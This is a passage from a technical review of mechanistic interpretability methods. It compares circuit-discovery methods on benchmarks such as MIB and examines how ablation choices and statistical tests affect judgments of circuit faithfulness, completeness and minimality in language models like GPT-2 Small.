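| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

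EAP-IG-inputs moves the input embeddings in steps from the counterfactual to the original prompt. EAP-IG-activations does the same with the activations of each layer in turn, so it needs more compute for models with more layers. Optimal ablation replaces an activation with a constant trained to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. Information flow routes compares the vectors that components write and read, without intervening on the model. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask. Most of the dashes mark runs that Mueller and colleagues left out because they would take more than a week or need more memory than an 80 GB GPU has.

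EAP-IG-inputs does best overall, but its lead is clearer on CPR than on CMD. Its mean CPR over the eleven combinations is 1.56, compared with 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for plain EAP. On CMD, where lower is better, the means are 0.068, 0.095 and 0.075 respectively. Plain EAP would be slightly ahead of EAP-IG-inputs on CMD without IOI in Qwen. The gap between these two methods is wider on the private test set, at 0.068 against 0.092, partly because plain EAP's CMD on the easy science questions in Llama rises from 0.11 to 0.20. That increase is larger than the difference between the two methods' means on either test set.

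Methods that select nodes do poorly on CMD, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the many edges each node brings. At small circuit sizes, one whole component would often have exceeded the edge limit, so they had to let these methods select single neurons. The results therefore show that node-level circuits use the edge limit inefficiently, but not that the methods rank nodes badly. These methods can even do best on CPR, as for MCQA in Llama, where node patching with IG has the highest CPR of all, 1.87, with a CMD of 0.33.

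### Where the known circuit disagrees

Exact edge patching, which the gradient methods approximate, has the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02. But its CMD on the same task in Qwen is 0.49, and its AUROC on the known circuit is 0.28, below the random control.

Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. Fewer prompts could well explain the result for Qwen. But noise from a small sample should pull AUROC towards 0.5, whereas 0.28 means that the method tended to rank the known edges below the others. Interactions between edges could cause that. However, exact patching does best on IOI in GPT-2 Small, which is the best-documented case of components that compensate for one another. Mueller and colleagues also note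 that uniform gradient sampling, which considers many edges together, does not perform best either.

Chance may also play a part. The three random runs averaged an AUROC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that scores on this one model can be off by several hundredths by chance, though 0.28 is further from 0.5 than that.

The ranking of ablation types also reverses between the known circuit and the trained language models. EAP with mean ablation has a higher AUROC than EAP with counterfactuals on the known circuit (0.78 against 0.73), but a worse CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small (0.29 against 0.03) and on every other combination of language model and task. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactuals to do better on the language models, because MIB also uses counterfactuals to evaluate the circuits and because counterfactuals isolate the difference between the two prompts more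 precisely. The first reason doesn't apply to the known circuit, since AUROC involves no ablation at the evaluation stage.

There is only weak evidence that counterfactual EAP owes its lead on language models to this match and not to better circuits. The comparison is between different models, and the gap of 0.05 in AUROC is no larger than the random control's error. One might also have expected counterfactuals to do better on the known-circuit model, since its training used the same kind of swap. A fairer test would evaluate both sets of circuits on the same language model with both kinds of ablation.

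EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner, does not stand out on the known circuit either. It ties for sixth place among the ten methods, level with information flow routes, which does badly on nearly every language model. This result does not support the main ranking, but it is not enough to overturn it, because it comes from only one known circuit, in a model with six layers of four heads.

### The 2025 shared task

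BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "no clear winner", since the best method depended on which score was used.

The highest CPR came from combining existing methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG (the parallel ensemble). They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, the learned-mask method (the sequential ensemble). Their hybrid averages all four sets of scores. These are the results on the private test set for the three combinations that every team had to enter:

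| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: MCQA, Qwen | Mean CPR | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrid beats the baseline by 0.24 in mean CPR and ties with it on CMD. About three quarters of the CPR gain comes from GPT-2 Small, where the circuits already far overshot the model. The tie on CMD may slightly understate the hybrid's performance, because the baseline's CMD values are those that Mueller and colleagues report for EAP-IG-activations, which is stronger on these three combinations. Mondorf and colleagues also chose the Edge Pruning settings by minimising CMD − CPR on validation data, so part of the improvement probably comes from tuning on the benchmark's scores.

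Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in their *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They computed the scores on ten resamples of the training data and found that the scores of 9.1% of edges changed sign at least once for IOI in GPT-2 Small, and 6.5% for MCQA in Qwen. Such an edge seems to help the task in one sample and hurt it in another, so they filtered out edges whose confidence interval was too close to zero. They divided the spread between resamples by √10, which makes the interval about three times too narrow, so the filter keeps more unstable edges than a 95% interval should.

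Nikankin and colleagues also tried reserving a share of the circuit for positive edges, and replaced the usual greedy selection with integer programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. For each of MIB's two scores, their chosen combination beat the greedy baseline on four of six model–task pairs. The margins were mostly small. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, for example, CMD improved from 0.0308 to 0.0294 and CPR from 2.490 to 2.506. Integer programming raised the total edge score considerably but faithfulness only a little. They take this as a sign that the edge scores do not measure the edges' real importance very well. This seems right, because finding a circuit with a higher total score cannot help much if the scores are poor measures of importance.

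Implementation details seem to matter more than these refinements. Nikankin and colleagues' baseline, EAP-IG with greedy selection, has a CPR of 2.49 on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues report 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs on the same public test set, perhaps partly because they mostly took the top-scoring edges. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published baselines.

For the same reason, differences of 0.01 in the organisers' summary are not very informative. Arad and colleagues label all their results as private-test scores, but their baseline figures match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set. Larger differences are more informative. On MCQA in Llama, the edge-selection entry has a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. The third team's method, which scores whole paths through the model instead of single edges, had a CMD of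 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen, much like exact edge patching. Success on GPT-2 Small is therefore a poor guide to performance even on the same task in another small model.

### The 2026 leaderboard

In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution was first on the official leaderboard, with a mean CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns one score per component or edge. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, softly replaces everything outside the top-scoring part with counterfactual activations, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Training on all sizes at once produces a single ranking that can be used to extract circuits of any size. Arora and colleagues found that the method beat the runner-up on every combination, by 46% to 343%.

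A mean CPR of 5.6 cannot come from circuits that behave like the model, since perfect copies would score about 1. By the inequality above, the same circuits must have a mean CMD of at least 4.6. Arora and colleagues list unbounded overshoot and the dominance of large circuits as flaws of CPR. They therefore introduced compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Overshoot does not raise this score, and small circuits count for much more than in CPR. Their method was still ahead of integrated gradients or close behind on compactness, so its success is not due only to overshoot.

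*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the released Matryoshka circuits with its own method, JuntaLearner, on all twelve combinations. The comparison used node-level circuits, so it did not test the edge-level leaderboard entry. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. Summed over the twelve combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka, so their mean CMDs were 0.24 and 0.92. Although Matryoshka is the best available method by CPR, its node-level circuits have a worse mean CMD than MIB's random edge rankings, which average 0.72.

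JuntaLearner addresses the weakness of scoring components one at a time by patching sets of components together. It learns which sets change the output most and shrinks the sets as training goes on. IOI in GPT-2 Small shows why this could matter. Patching the regular Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the Backup Name Movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held downstream components at their original values so that the backups could not take over, the effects were 1.16 for the regular Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

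In practice the gain over simpler methods was small. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, with circuits made only of attention heads, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model had a mean faithfulness score of 0.59. Patching each head separately and ranking heads by signed effect also scored 0.59, and Matryoshka scored 0.58. These scores avoid both flaws that Arora and colleagues describe, because they cap faithfulness at 1 and use a logarithmic scale for circuit size. JuntaLearner was clearly faster on Llama, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

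Other work from 2026 has not displaced the older gradient methods on CMD. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) presents a method that does about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on both scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the library by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, still recommends EAP-IG as its default. EAP-IG is a sensible choice for finding a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its errors, but the evidence is now stronger for Matryoshka attribution when the main goal is to find the components that favour the right answer.

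## Checking whether the faithfulness score ranks circuits correctly

Rankings of discovery methods on trained language models depend on faithfulness, measured either as a single score or as a summary over circuit sizes such as CPR or CMD. Running a circuit on its own requires replacing the rest of the model with something, so the score partly measures the replacement. If a different circuit would rank first with an equally reasonable replacement, the ranking depends on the choice of replacement as well as on the circuits.

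### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a model. They looked at seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two used the same combination of choices. The last column of the table shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they measured the faithfulness of the IOI circuit.

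| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP layers; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; sparse features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the activation on another prompt, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones | Specific |
| Direction | Disrupt a run on the original prompt, or restore original activations in a run on the counterfactual | Disrupt |
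| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

What counts as a good result depends on the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. Ablating everything outside a good circuit should preserve the model's performance, while ablating the circuit itself should destroy it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses both tests for circuits made of single neurons. Another test starts from the counterfactual and restores only the circuit's original activations, which should recover the right answer. This test is less strict about where the information flows, because the restored signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit.

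On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues varied three of the six choices: component type, replacement value and token positions. In the original test, the circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave an average close to 150%, according to their blog post of the same title. The results differ because node ablation keeps every connection between two heads in the circuit, including some that the published circuit leaves out, such as those from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers. The 87% was therefore measured on a larger circuit than the published one.

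Replacing activations with those from another prompt (resampling) gave lower scores than replacing them with means. The difference was clear for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Ablating at all token positions, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.

Mean ablation and resampling can give different results because the model is not linear. Let f(x, y) be the output when the circuit has activations x and the rest of the model has activations y. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), the output for an average y that may never occur. Resampling computes f(x, y) for a real y from another prompt, and one can average the outputs over many such prompts.

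The choice of ablation method can completely change how faithful a circuit appears. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when they ablated with activations from prompts about players of other sports instead of mean activations. A fully mean-ablated model performs at chance, getting a third of the answers right, whereas activations from the other prompts make a specific wrong answer more likely.

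The IOI score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% using only about four prompts. They suspect that means over so few prompts are noisy and push the model towards particular wrong names.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Dividing the averages gives 3/3 = 100%, but averaging the two percentages gives (200% + 80%)/2 = 140%. Miller and colleagues consider the second calculation more natural, and it gave much higher scores for IOI. However, a prompt on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the average, because that difference is the denominator. Some IOI prompts scored over 10,000%. A median would avoid this problem, and showing the spread would reveal how few prompts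 score close to 100%.

### A known circuit also depends on the ablation

Using a compiled model, whose circuit is known, does not necessarily avoid these problems. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on two models compiled with Tracr, one of which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The methods only partly recovered the supposedly correct circuits, and Miller and colleagues traced the errors to how those circuits had been defined.

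In the fraction model, the disputed edge runs directly from the input to the attention head, which uses it only for the position of each token. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, so Conmy and colleagues, who defined the circuit by zero ablation, included the edge. Resampling the edge changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt. All three methods use or approximate resampling, so their results gave no reason to keep this edge, even though it was in the reference circuit.

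When Miller and colleagues redefined the circuits by resampling, all three methods recovered them perfectly in both models. ACDC needed no other change. The other two, subnetwork probing and a gradient method called head importance scoring, had originally scored nodes and kept every edge between two important nodes. Some of those edges can be unimportant, so Miller and colleagues also changed these two methods to score edges directly.

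Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether the task is defined to include keeping track of positions. Both definitions are valid, so a known circuit is correct only relative to a particular kind of ablation.

Mismatched ablations do not explain every error. In Tan and colleagues' tests on InterpBench, ACDC missed many of the known edges even though it searches with the same kind of swap that strict IIT uses in training.

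### Misranking among circuits of equal size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit could do better just by keeping more of the model. They used ten tasks from InterpBench and four for which researchers had found circuits by hand in pretrained language models: IOI, Docstring (completing Python documentation), Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym) and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41.

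Each circuit has two scores:

- F, the validation faithfulness, is the negative KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 prompts.
- Q, the held-out behaviour, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of valid answers, meaning year endings above the starting one.

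The faithfulness score F misranks two circuits A and B if Q(A) > Q(B) but F(A) < F(B). Geng and colleagues calculated F by replacing activations with resampled values, means or zeros, but always used resampled values for Q. When resampling, they took replacement activations for each prompt from three other prompts and averaged the results.

Their first experiment edited the reference circuits directly instead of using a discovery method. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of each circuit's components with others from outside it, then compared the edited circuits with one another. Under resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 6.2% under means and 53.4% under zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. In the pairs that F misranked under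 zeros, the circuit with the higher F had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average.

When Geng and colleagues compared the IOI reference circuit with its edited versions, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of the pairs and mean ablation misranked 33.9%, so zero ablation was not always the worst choice.

The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods, each run 30 times per task on different prompts. The table gives the misranking rates on the four language-model tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss in Q among misranked pairs, in percentage points.

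| Method | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The problem is less serious than the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling suggest, because most of the losses are small. The median loss is 0.67 points, which is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. A gap that small may not show which circuit is better, so some of these cases are probably due to noise in Q. The loss was at least 5 points in 36 of the 5,316 pairs (0.7%).

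A high rate can also mean that a method's circuits are all about equally good. EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling, but its circuits average a Q of 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, and circuits that similar are hard to rank with almost any score. The two circuits in each pair also come from the same method. The comparisons therefore show that faithfulness is a poor way to choose between repeated runs, but they do not directly test whether it ranks methods correctly, as a benchmark must.

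Changing the formula for F did not help much. Under resampling, the overall misranking rate on the four tasks was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with the difference in probability between right and wrong answers.

### Whether the altered context causes misranking

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Components inside the circuit receive replaced inputs, so they compute under different conditions than in the full model. One circuit may perform better than another under these conditions without being a better account of the model.

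To test this, they selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss in Q of at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the connections outside the circuits to their full-model values on the same prompt and left the rest ablated. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of connections, ranging from 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a success if F then favoured the circuit with the higher original Q on both sets of prompts.

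They found a successful selection for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of those pairs, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and the median number of restored connections at that level was only 17. Since the circuits stayed the same, this is good evidence that the replaced inputs affect how the circuits are ranked.

The search result is weaker evidence that those inputs caused an error. With 50 attempts per pair, the search might reverse a correct order just as easily, especially when the two circuits are similar. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses their order.

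Q also depends on ablation, which is a problem because half of the 100 cases came from pairs that F misranked under resampling. In these cases, the "better" circuit was given that label when inputs were replaced, and the experiment partly undoes this kind of replacement. Geng and colleagues did not recalculate Q after restoring the connections.

For the same reason, the 53.4% on Greater-Than is an error rate only if resampling is the right standard. Otherwise, it shows only that zeros and resampling rank the circuits very differently. Resampling from other Greater-Than prompts preserves what these prompts have in common, probably including the cue that a two-digit number comes next, while zeros remove this shared information. A circuit that lacks the components supplying the cue could therefore do well on Q and badly under zeros, and both results would be informative.

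Geng and colleagues give some evidence that Q measures something useful. The known InterpBench circuits have a Q of 97% to 100%, the IOI reference circuit has 99%, and Q generally falls as more of a circuit's components are swapped out. This shows that Q can detect serious damage, but not that it can distinguish between two good circuits.

The Docstring reference circuit has a Q of only 34%. In its original test, it gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. That test ablated nodes, whereas Geng and colleagues ablated edges, so the low Q may reflect the same gap between the two methods that Miller and colleagues found for IOI.

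Known circuits offer a partial check on Q. Under resampling, F and Q disagreed in 50 of 1,769 comparisons between a known InterpBench circuit and an edited version, and never by 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, they disagreed in 129 of 180 such comparisons for one model, with an average loss of 61 points. This clear failure to identify the known circuit is expected with zero ablation on InterpBench, because strict IIT lets nodes outside the circuit contribute constants that the model relies on.

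### Faithfulness and overlap can disagree

Overlap with a hand-found circuit can't replace ablation because it measures something else. A circuit can contain the right heads but lack the edges that connect them. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both shared many nodes with reference circuits, but EAP-IG's were more faithful.

The opposite can happen too. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small and measured faithfulness using both counterfactual activations and zeros as replacement values. They also counted how many of 15 heads from the reference circuit were among each method's 15 highest-scoring components. The six methods included EAP-GP, a version of EAP-IG that adapts its path between the two prompts to the model; IBCircuit, which learns a mask without needing counterfactual prompts; and CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant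 and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model.

| Method | Faithfulness, counterfactual | Faithfulness, zeros | Reference heads in top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

With zero ablation, CD-T's circuit gets the best faithfulness score even though it contains none of the reference heads. EAP-GP's circuit contains the most reference heads but gets the second-worst score. With counterfactual activations instead of zeros, EAP-GP ties for first.

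The data from Seth and colleagues do not fully support their description of CD-T's circuit as faithful but different from the one in the literature. The overlap column covers only 15 components, but the circuits in the faithfulness columns are much larger. At the same setting, their circuits in other models keep about 70% of all components, which would be about 109 of the 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small. Even a random selection of that size would contain ten or eleven of the 15 reference heads on average, so CD-T's full circuit may well include most of them.

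The reference is also incomplete because it contains only attention heads. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLP layers, so they can't match it. Gupta and colleagues showed by patching that the model needs its first MLP layer for this task, so ranking MLP layers highly is not necessarily a mistake. Seth and colleagues also ran each method with only one random seed. A fair test would calculate overlap and faithfulness for the same small circuit and include the MLP layers in the reference.

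### A procedure for comparing circuits

1. State the question first, because it determines the ablation. Zeros test whether the IOI circuit can produce the answer from scratch, including the decision to output a name. Means or activations from other IOI prompts test whether it can choose the right name when the rest of the model already indicates that a name comes next. Means also need a stated dataset. A commenter on Miller and colleagues' post pointed out that means over ordinary web text should work much like zeros, and they agreed.

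2. Fix all six choices before running any discovery method, along with the prompts, the score and the order of averaging. This prevents anyone from picking the ablation that suits their method. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for a circuit that specifies edges, and position-specific ablation for one that specifies positions. Any reference circuit should use the same kind of ablation as the methods.

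3. Compare circuits of the same size, and count size in the same way for all of them. One InterpBench circuit has 30 listed edges, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 edges to reproduce what it does under node ablation.

4. Include random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and all 75 beat every random set. This is a low bar for a good method, but it can expose a score that is easy to achieve. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, Seth and colleagues' EAP-IG circuit had a perfect faithfulness of 1.00 with counterfactual activations, yet it beat random circuits of the same size by a factor of only 1.2.

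5. Report the results under several replacement values, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with means. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition on every prompt, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. In other cases the choice reverses the result. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests that recovered 85% of the behaviour with counterfactual activations, but favoured complying when they set the rest of the model to zero. If two circuits change places in this way, or differ by only a few answers, the comparison should not name a winner.

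## Testing a claim that a circuit performs a task

Comparing circuits can show which candidate is best, but even the best one may not do what researchers claim. The claim "this circuit performs the task" is too vague to test. It could mean that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself, that the model cannot do the task without it, or that every part of it matters. It could also mean that the circuit handles all versions of the task, or that it serves this task and not others. A circuit can meet one of these standards and fail the rest, so each needs its own test.

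### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness rules out a circuit that lacks something essential, but it cannot reveal a second mechanism that does the same job. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and has a logit difference of 3 whenever at least one of them works. C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful, even though it is only half of the mechanism.

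Completeness covers this case. Let F be the average logit difference, and let M \ K and C \ K be the model and the circuit after ablating a set of components K. A circuit is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every set K within the circuit. In other words, circuit and model should still behave alike after the same damage. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit and it scores 0. The model still has C₂ and scores 3, so the circuit is incomplete.

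A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that built up a subset one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. Random subsets and whole classes produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The published IOI circuit is therefore incomplete, and it is hard to tell what it lacks because the subsets that produce large gaps mix heads from several classes. It is still more complete than the naive circuit, which leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Movers. Random subsets were enough to show that the naive circuit is incomplete, although it is about as faithful as the published one.

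Minimality rules out components that contribute nothing. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The set K is necessary because of redundancy. In a circuit made of both C₁ and C₂, removing part of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ works. After ablating C₂, the same removal takes the score from 3 to 0. Every head in the IOI circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K. That is only about 0.04, and Wang and colleagues picked K separately for each head. Without knowing how often an irrelevant head would do as well, it is hard to say what passing this test is worth.

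### Three strict tests

Shi and colleagues raised the same objection to all three criteria and developed hypothesis tests to replace them. A hypothesis test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be too improbable under it, and Shi and colleagues set the limit at 5%. In their three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

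The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outperforms the model. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher on about half of the prompts. Let p be the probability that the circuit scores higher on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the test statistic is the distance between 1/2 and the observed share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher.

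This test ignores how much the circuit and the model differ. A circuit whose logit difference is 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the others would pass, while one whose logit difference is 0.001 too low on every prompt would fail. Even a perfect copy would fail, because it never outperforms the model. Shi and colleagues therefore did not apply the test to circuits in compiled models and counted them as passing because they match the model by design.

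The independence test ablates the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit alone performs the task, the ablated model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score on that prompt. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships. Shuffling the full model's scores among the prompts many times shows how large HSIC gets by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the unshuffled data.

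The independence test doesn't directly measure whether the remainder can do the task. The remainder could answer every prompt correctly and still pass the test, if its margins were unrelated to the full model's. It could also fail the test without being able to do the task, for instance if both margins tend to be higher for common names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures necessity more directly, using the accuracy of the remainder alone, which should be close to zero if the circuit is necessary.

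The minimality test looks for edges that could go. For each edge, one measures how much the circuit's score changes on average after removing it, but it is not obvious how small a change must be to count as negligible. Shi and colleagues solved this by adding edges that are probably useless:

1. Add a random path from input to output to the circuit, with at least one edge that the circuit did not have. They call the result an inflated circuit.
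2. Remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times (10,000 for IOI and Greater-Than) to get a reference distribution for useless edges.
4. Remove a real edge from the original circuit and count how many of the reference changes are smaller than the resulting change.

The null hypothesis is that the real edge matters more than at least 90% of the reference edges. Rejecting it means the edge is unnecessary, and a circuit passes if it has no such edges. Testing many edges at the 5% level would produce false alarms, so Shi and colleagues divided the 5% by the number of edges. In a circuit with 50 edges, each test would use the 0.1% level. With 1,000 reference edges, a real edge would then count as unnecessary if it outranked about 870 or fewer of them.

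Removing one edge at a time can mislead in both directions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes local minimality, where removing any single component breaks the circuit, from cardinal minimality, where no smaller valid circuit exists. A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components. For example, if one component adds 5 and another subtracts 5, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both does not.

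Redundancy causes the opposite error. In the circuit made of C₁ and C₂, removing any single edge has no effect, so every edge would count as unnecessary under Shi and colleagues' test. The circuit would still be minimal by Wang and colleagues' criterion.

### How six published circuits did

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits in models compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of the compiled models computes the fraction of "x" tokens and the other reverses a sequence. The induction circuit, from a two-layer model, continues repeated text, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits come from GPT-2 Small.

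| Circuit | Prompts on which it outperforms the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | – | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Reversal (compiled) | – | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail (0.01) | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail (0.000) | fail |

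The caption of the preprint's results table defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the text and p-values show that a tick means a pass, which in these tests is a retained null hypothesis.

The docstring circuit passed only one test, minimality, and that result is doubtful. The circuit is minimal according to the main text, but the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal. Also according to the appendix, fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the reference edges. Shi and colleagues could also remove a few of the circuit's edges without affecting faithfulness. They explain that the reference edges had almost no effect in this small model, so even an edge with a tiny effect stood out.

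Of the four circuits, the induction circuit passes the most tests, two out of three, but it also outperforms its model least often. That comparison counts only wins and losses, so it does not measure the size of the gap in performance. Two passes do not amount to a high overall grade, because a circuit can be well localised and free of waste without reproducing the model's performance.

For the circuits that failed the minimality test, Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important. They could remove about 50% of the Greater-Than edges and 20% of the IOI edges with little loss of faithfulness. This suggests that the published Greater-Than circuit is much larger than the task requires. The IOI result is harder to interpret. The Backup Name Movers do little while the regular Name Movers work, so their edges were probably among the first removed. Wang and colleagues included these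 backup heads to make the circuit more complete, so removing their edges would make it smaller but less complete.

Passing one of the strict tests is weak evidence, because a circuit can pass just because it was tested on too few prompts. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on a quarter of the prompts, about as often as the IOI circuit does. With 20 prompts, the equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.13 and the circuit passes. With 200 prompts, the same rate gives a p-value of about 0.00001 and the circuit fails.

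Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. This matters most for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test, because that task's dataset has only 40 sequences. The HSIC values do not show whether the small dataset explains this pass, since HSIC rounds to 0.001 for induction, IOI and docstring, but only induction passes.

More data alone would not fix the independence test, because the test allows no dependence at all, and with enough prompts a circuit would fail over even a trivial amount. A better test would set an acceptable level of dependence and use the null hypothesis that the actual dependence is greater. Researchers would then need good data to pass, whereas having little data currently makes passing easier. They could also run the existing tests on circuits with a few important edges missing, to see whether the tests detect the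 damage.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Shi and colleagues' other two tests, for sufficiency and partial necessity, set a lower standard but require evidence in the circuit's favor. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, and the circuit passes only if that hypothesis is rejected.

The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random one with a probability of at most 0.9. The statistic is the number of random circuits that it beats. Shi and colleagues drew 100 of them, each built from random paths between input and output. If the true probability is exactly 0.9, the number of wins X follows a binomial distribution, so that

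P(X ≥ 95) ≈ 0.058 and P(X ≥ 96) ≈ 0.024.

At the 5% level, the circuit must therefore beat at least 96 of the 100, even though beating 95 would already put it above 90%.

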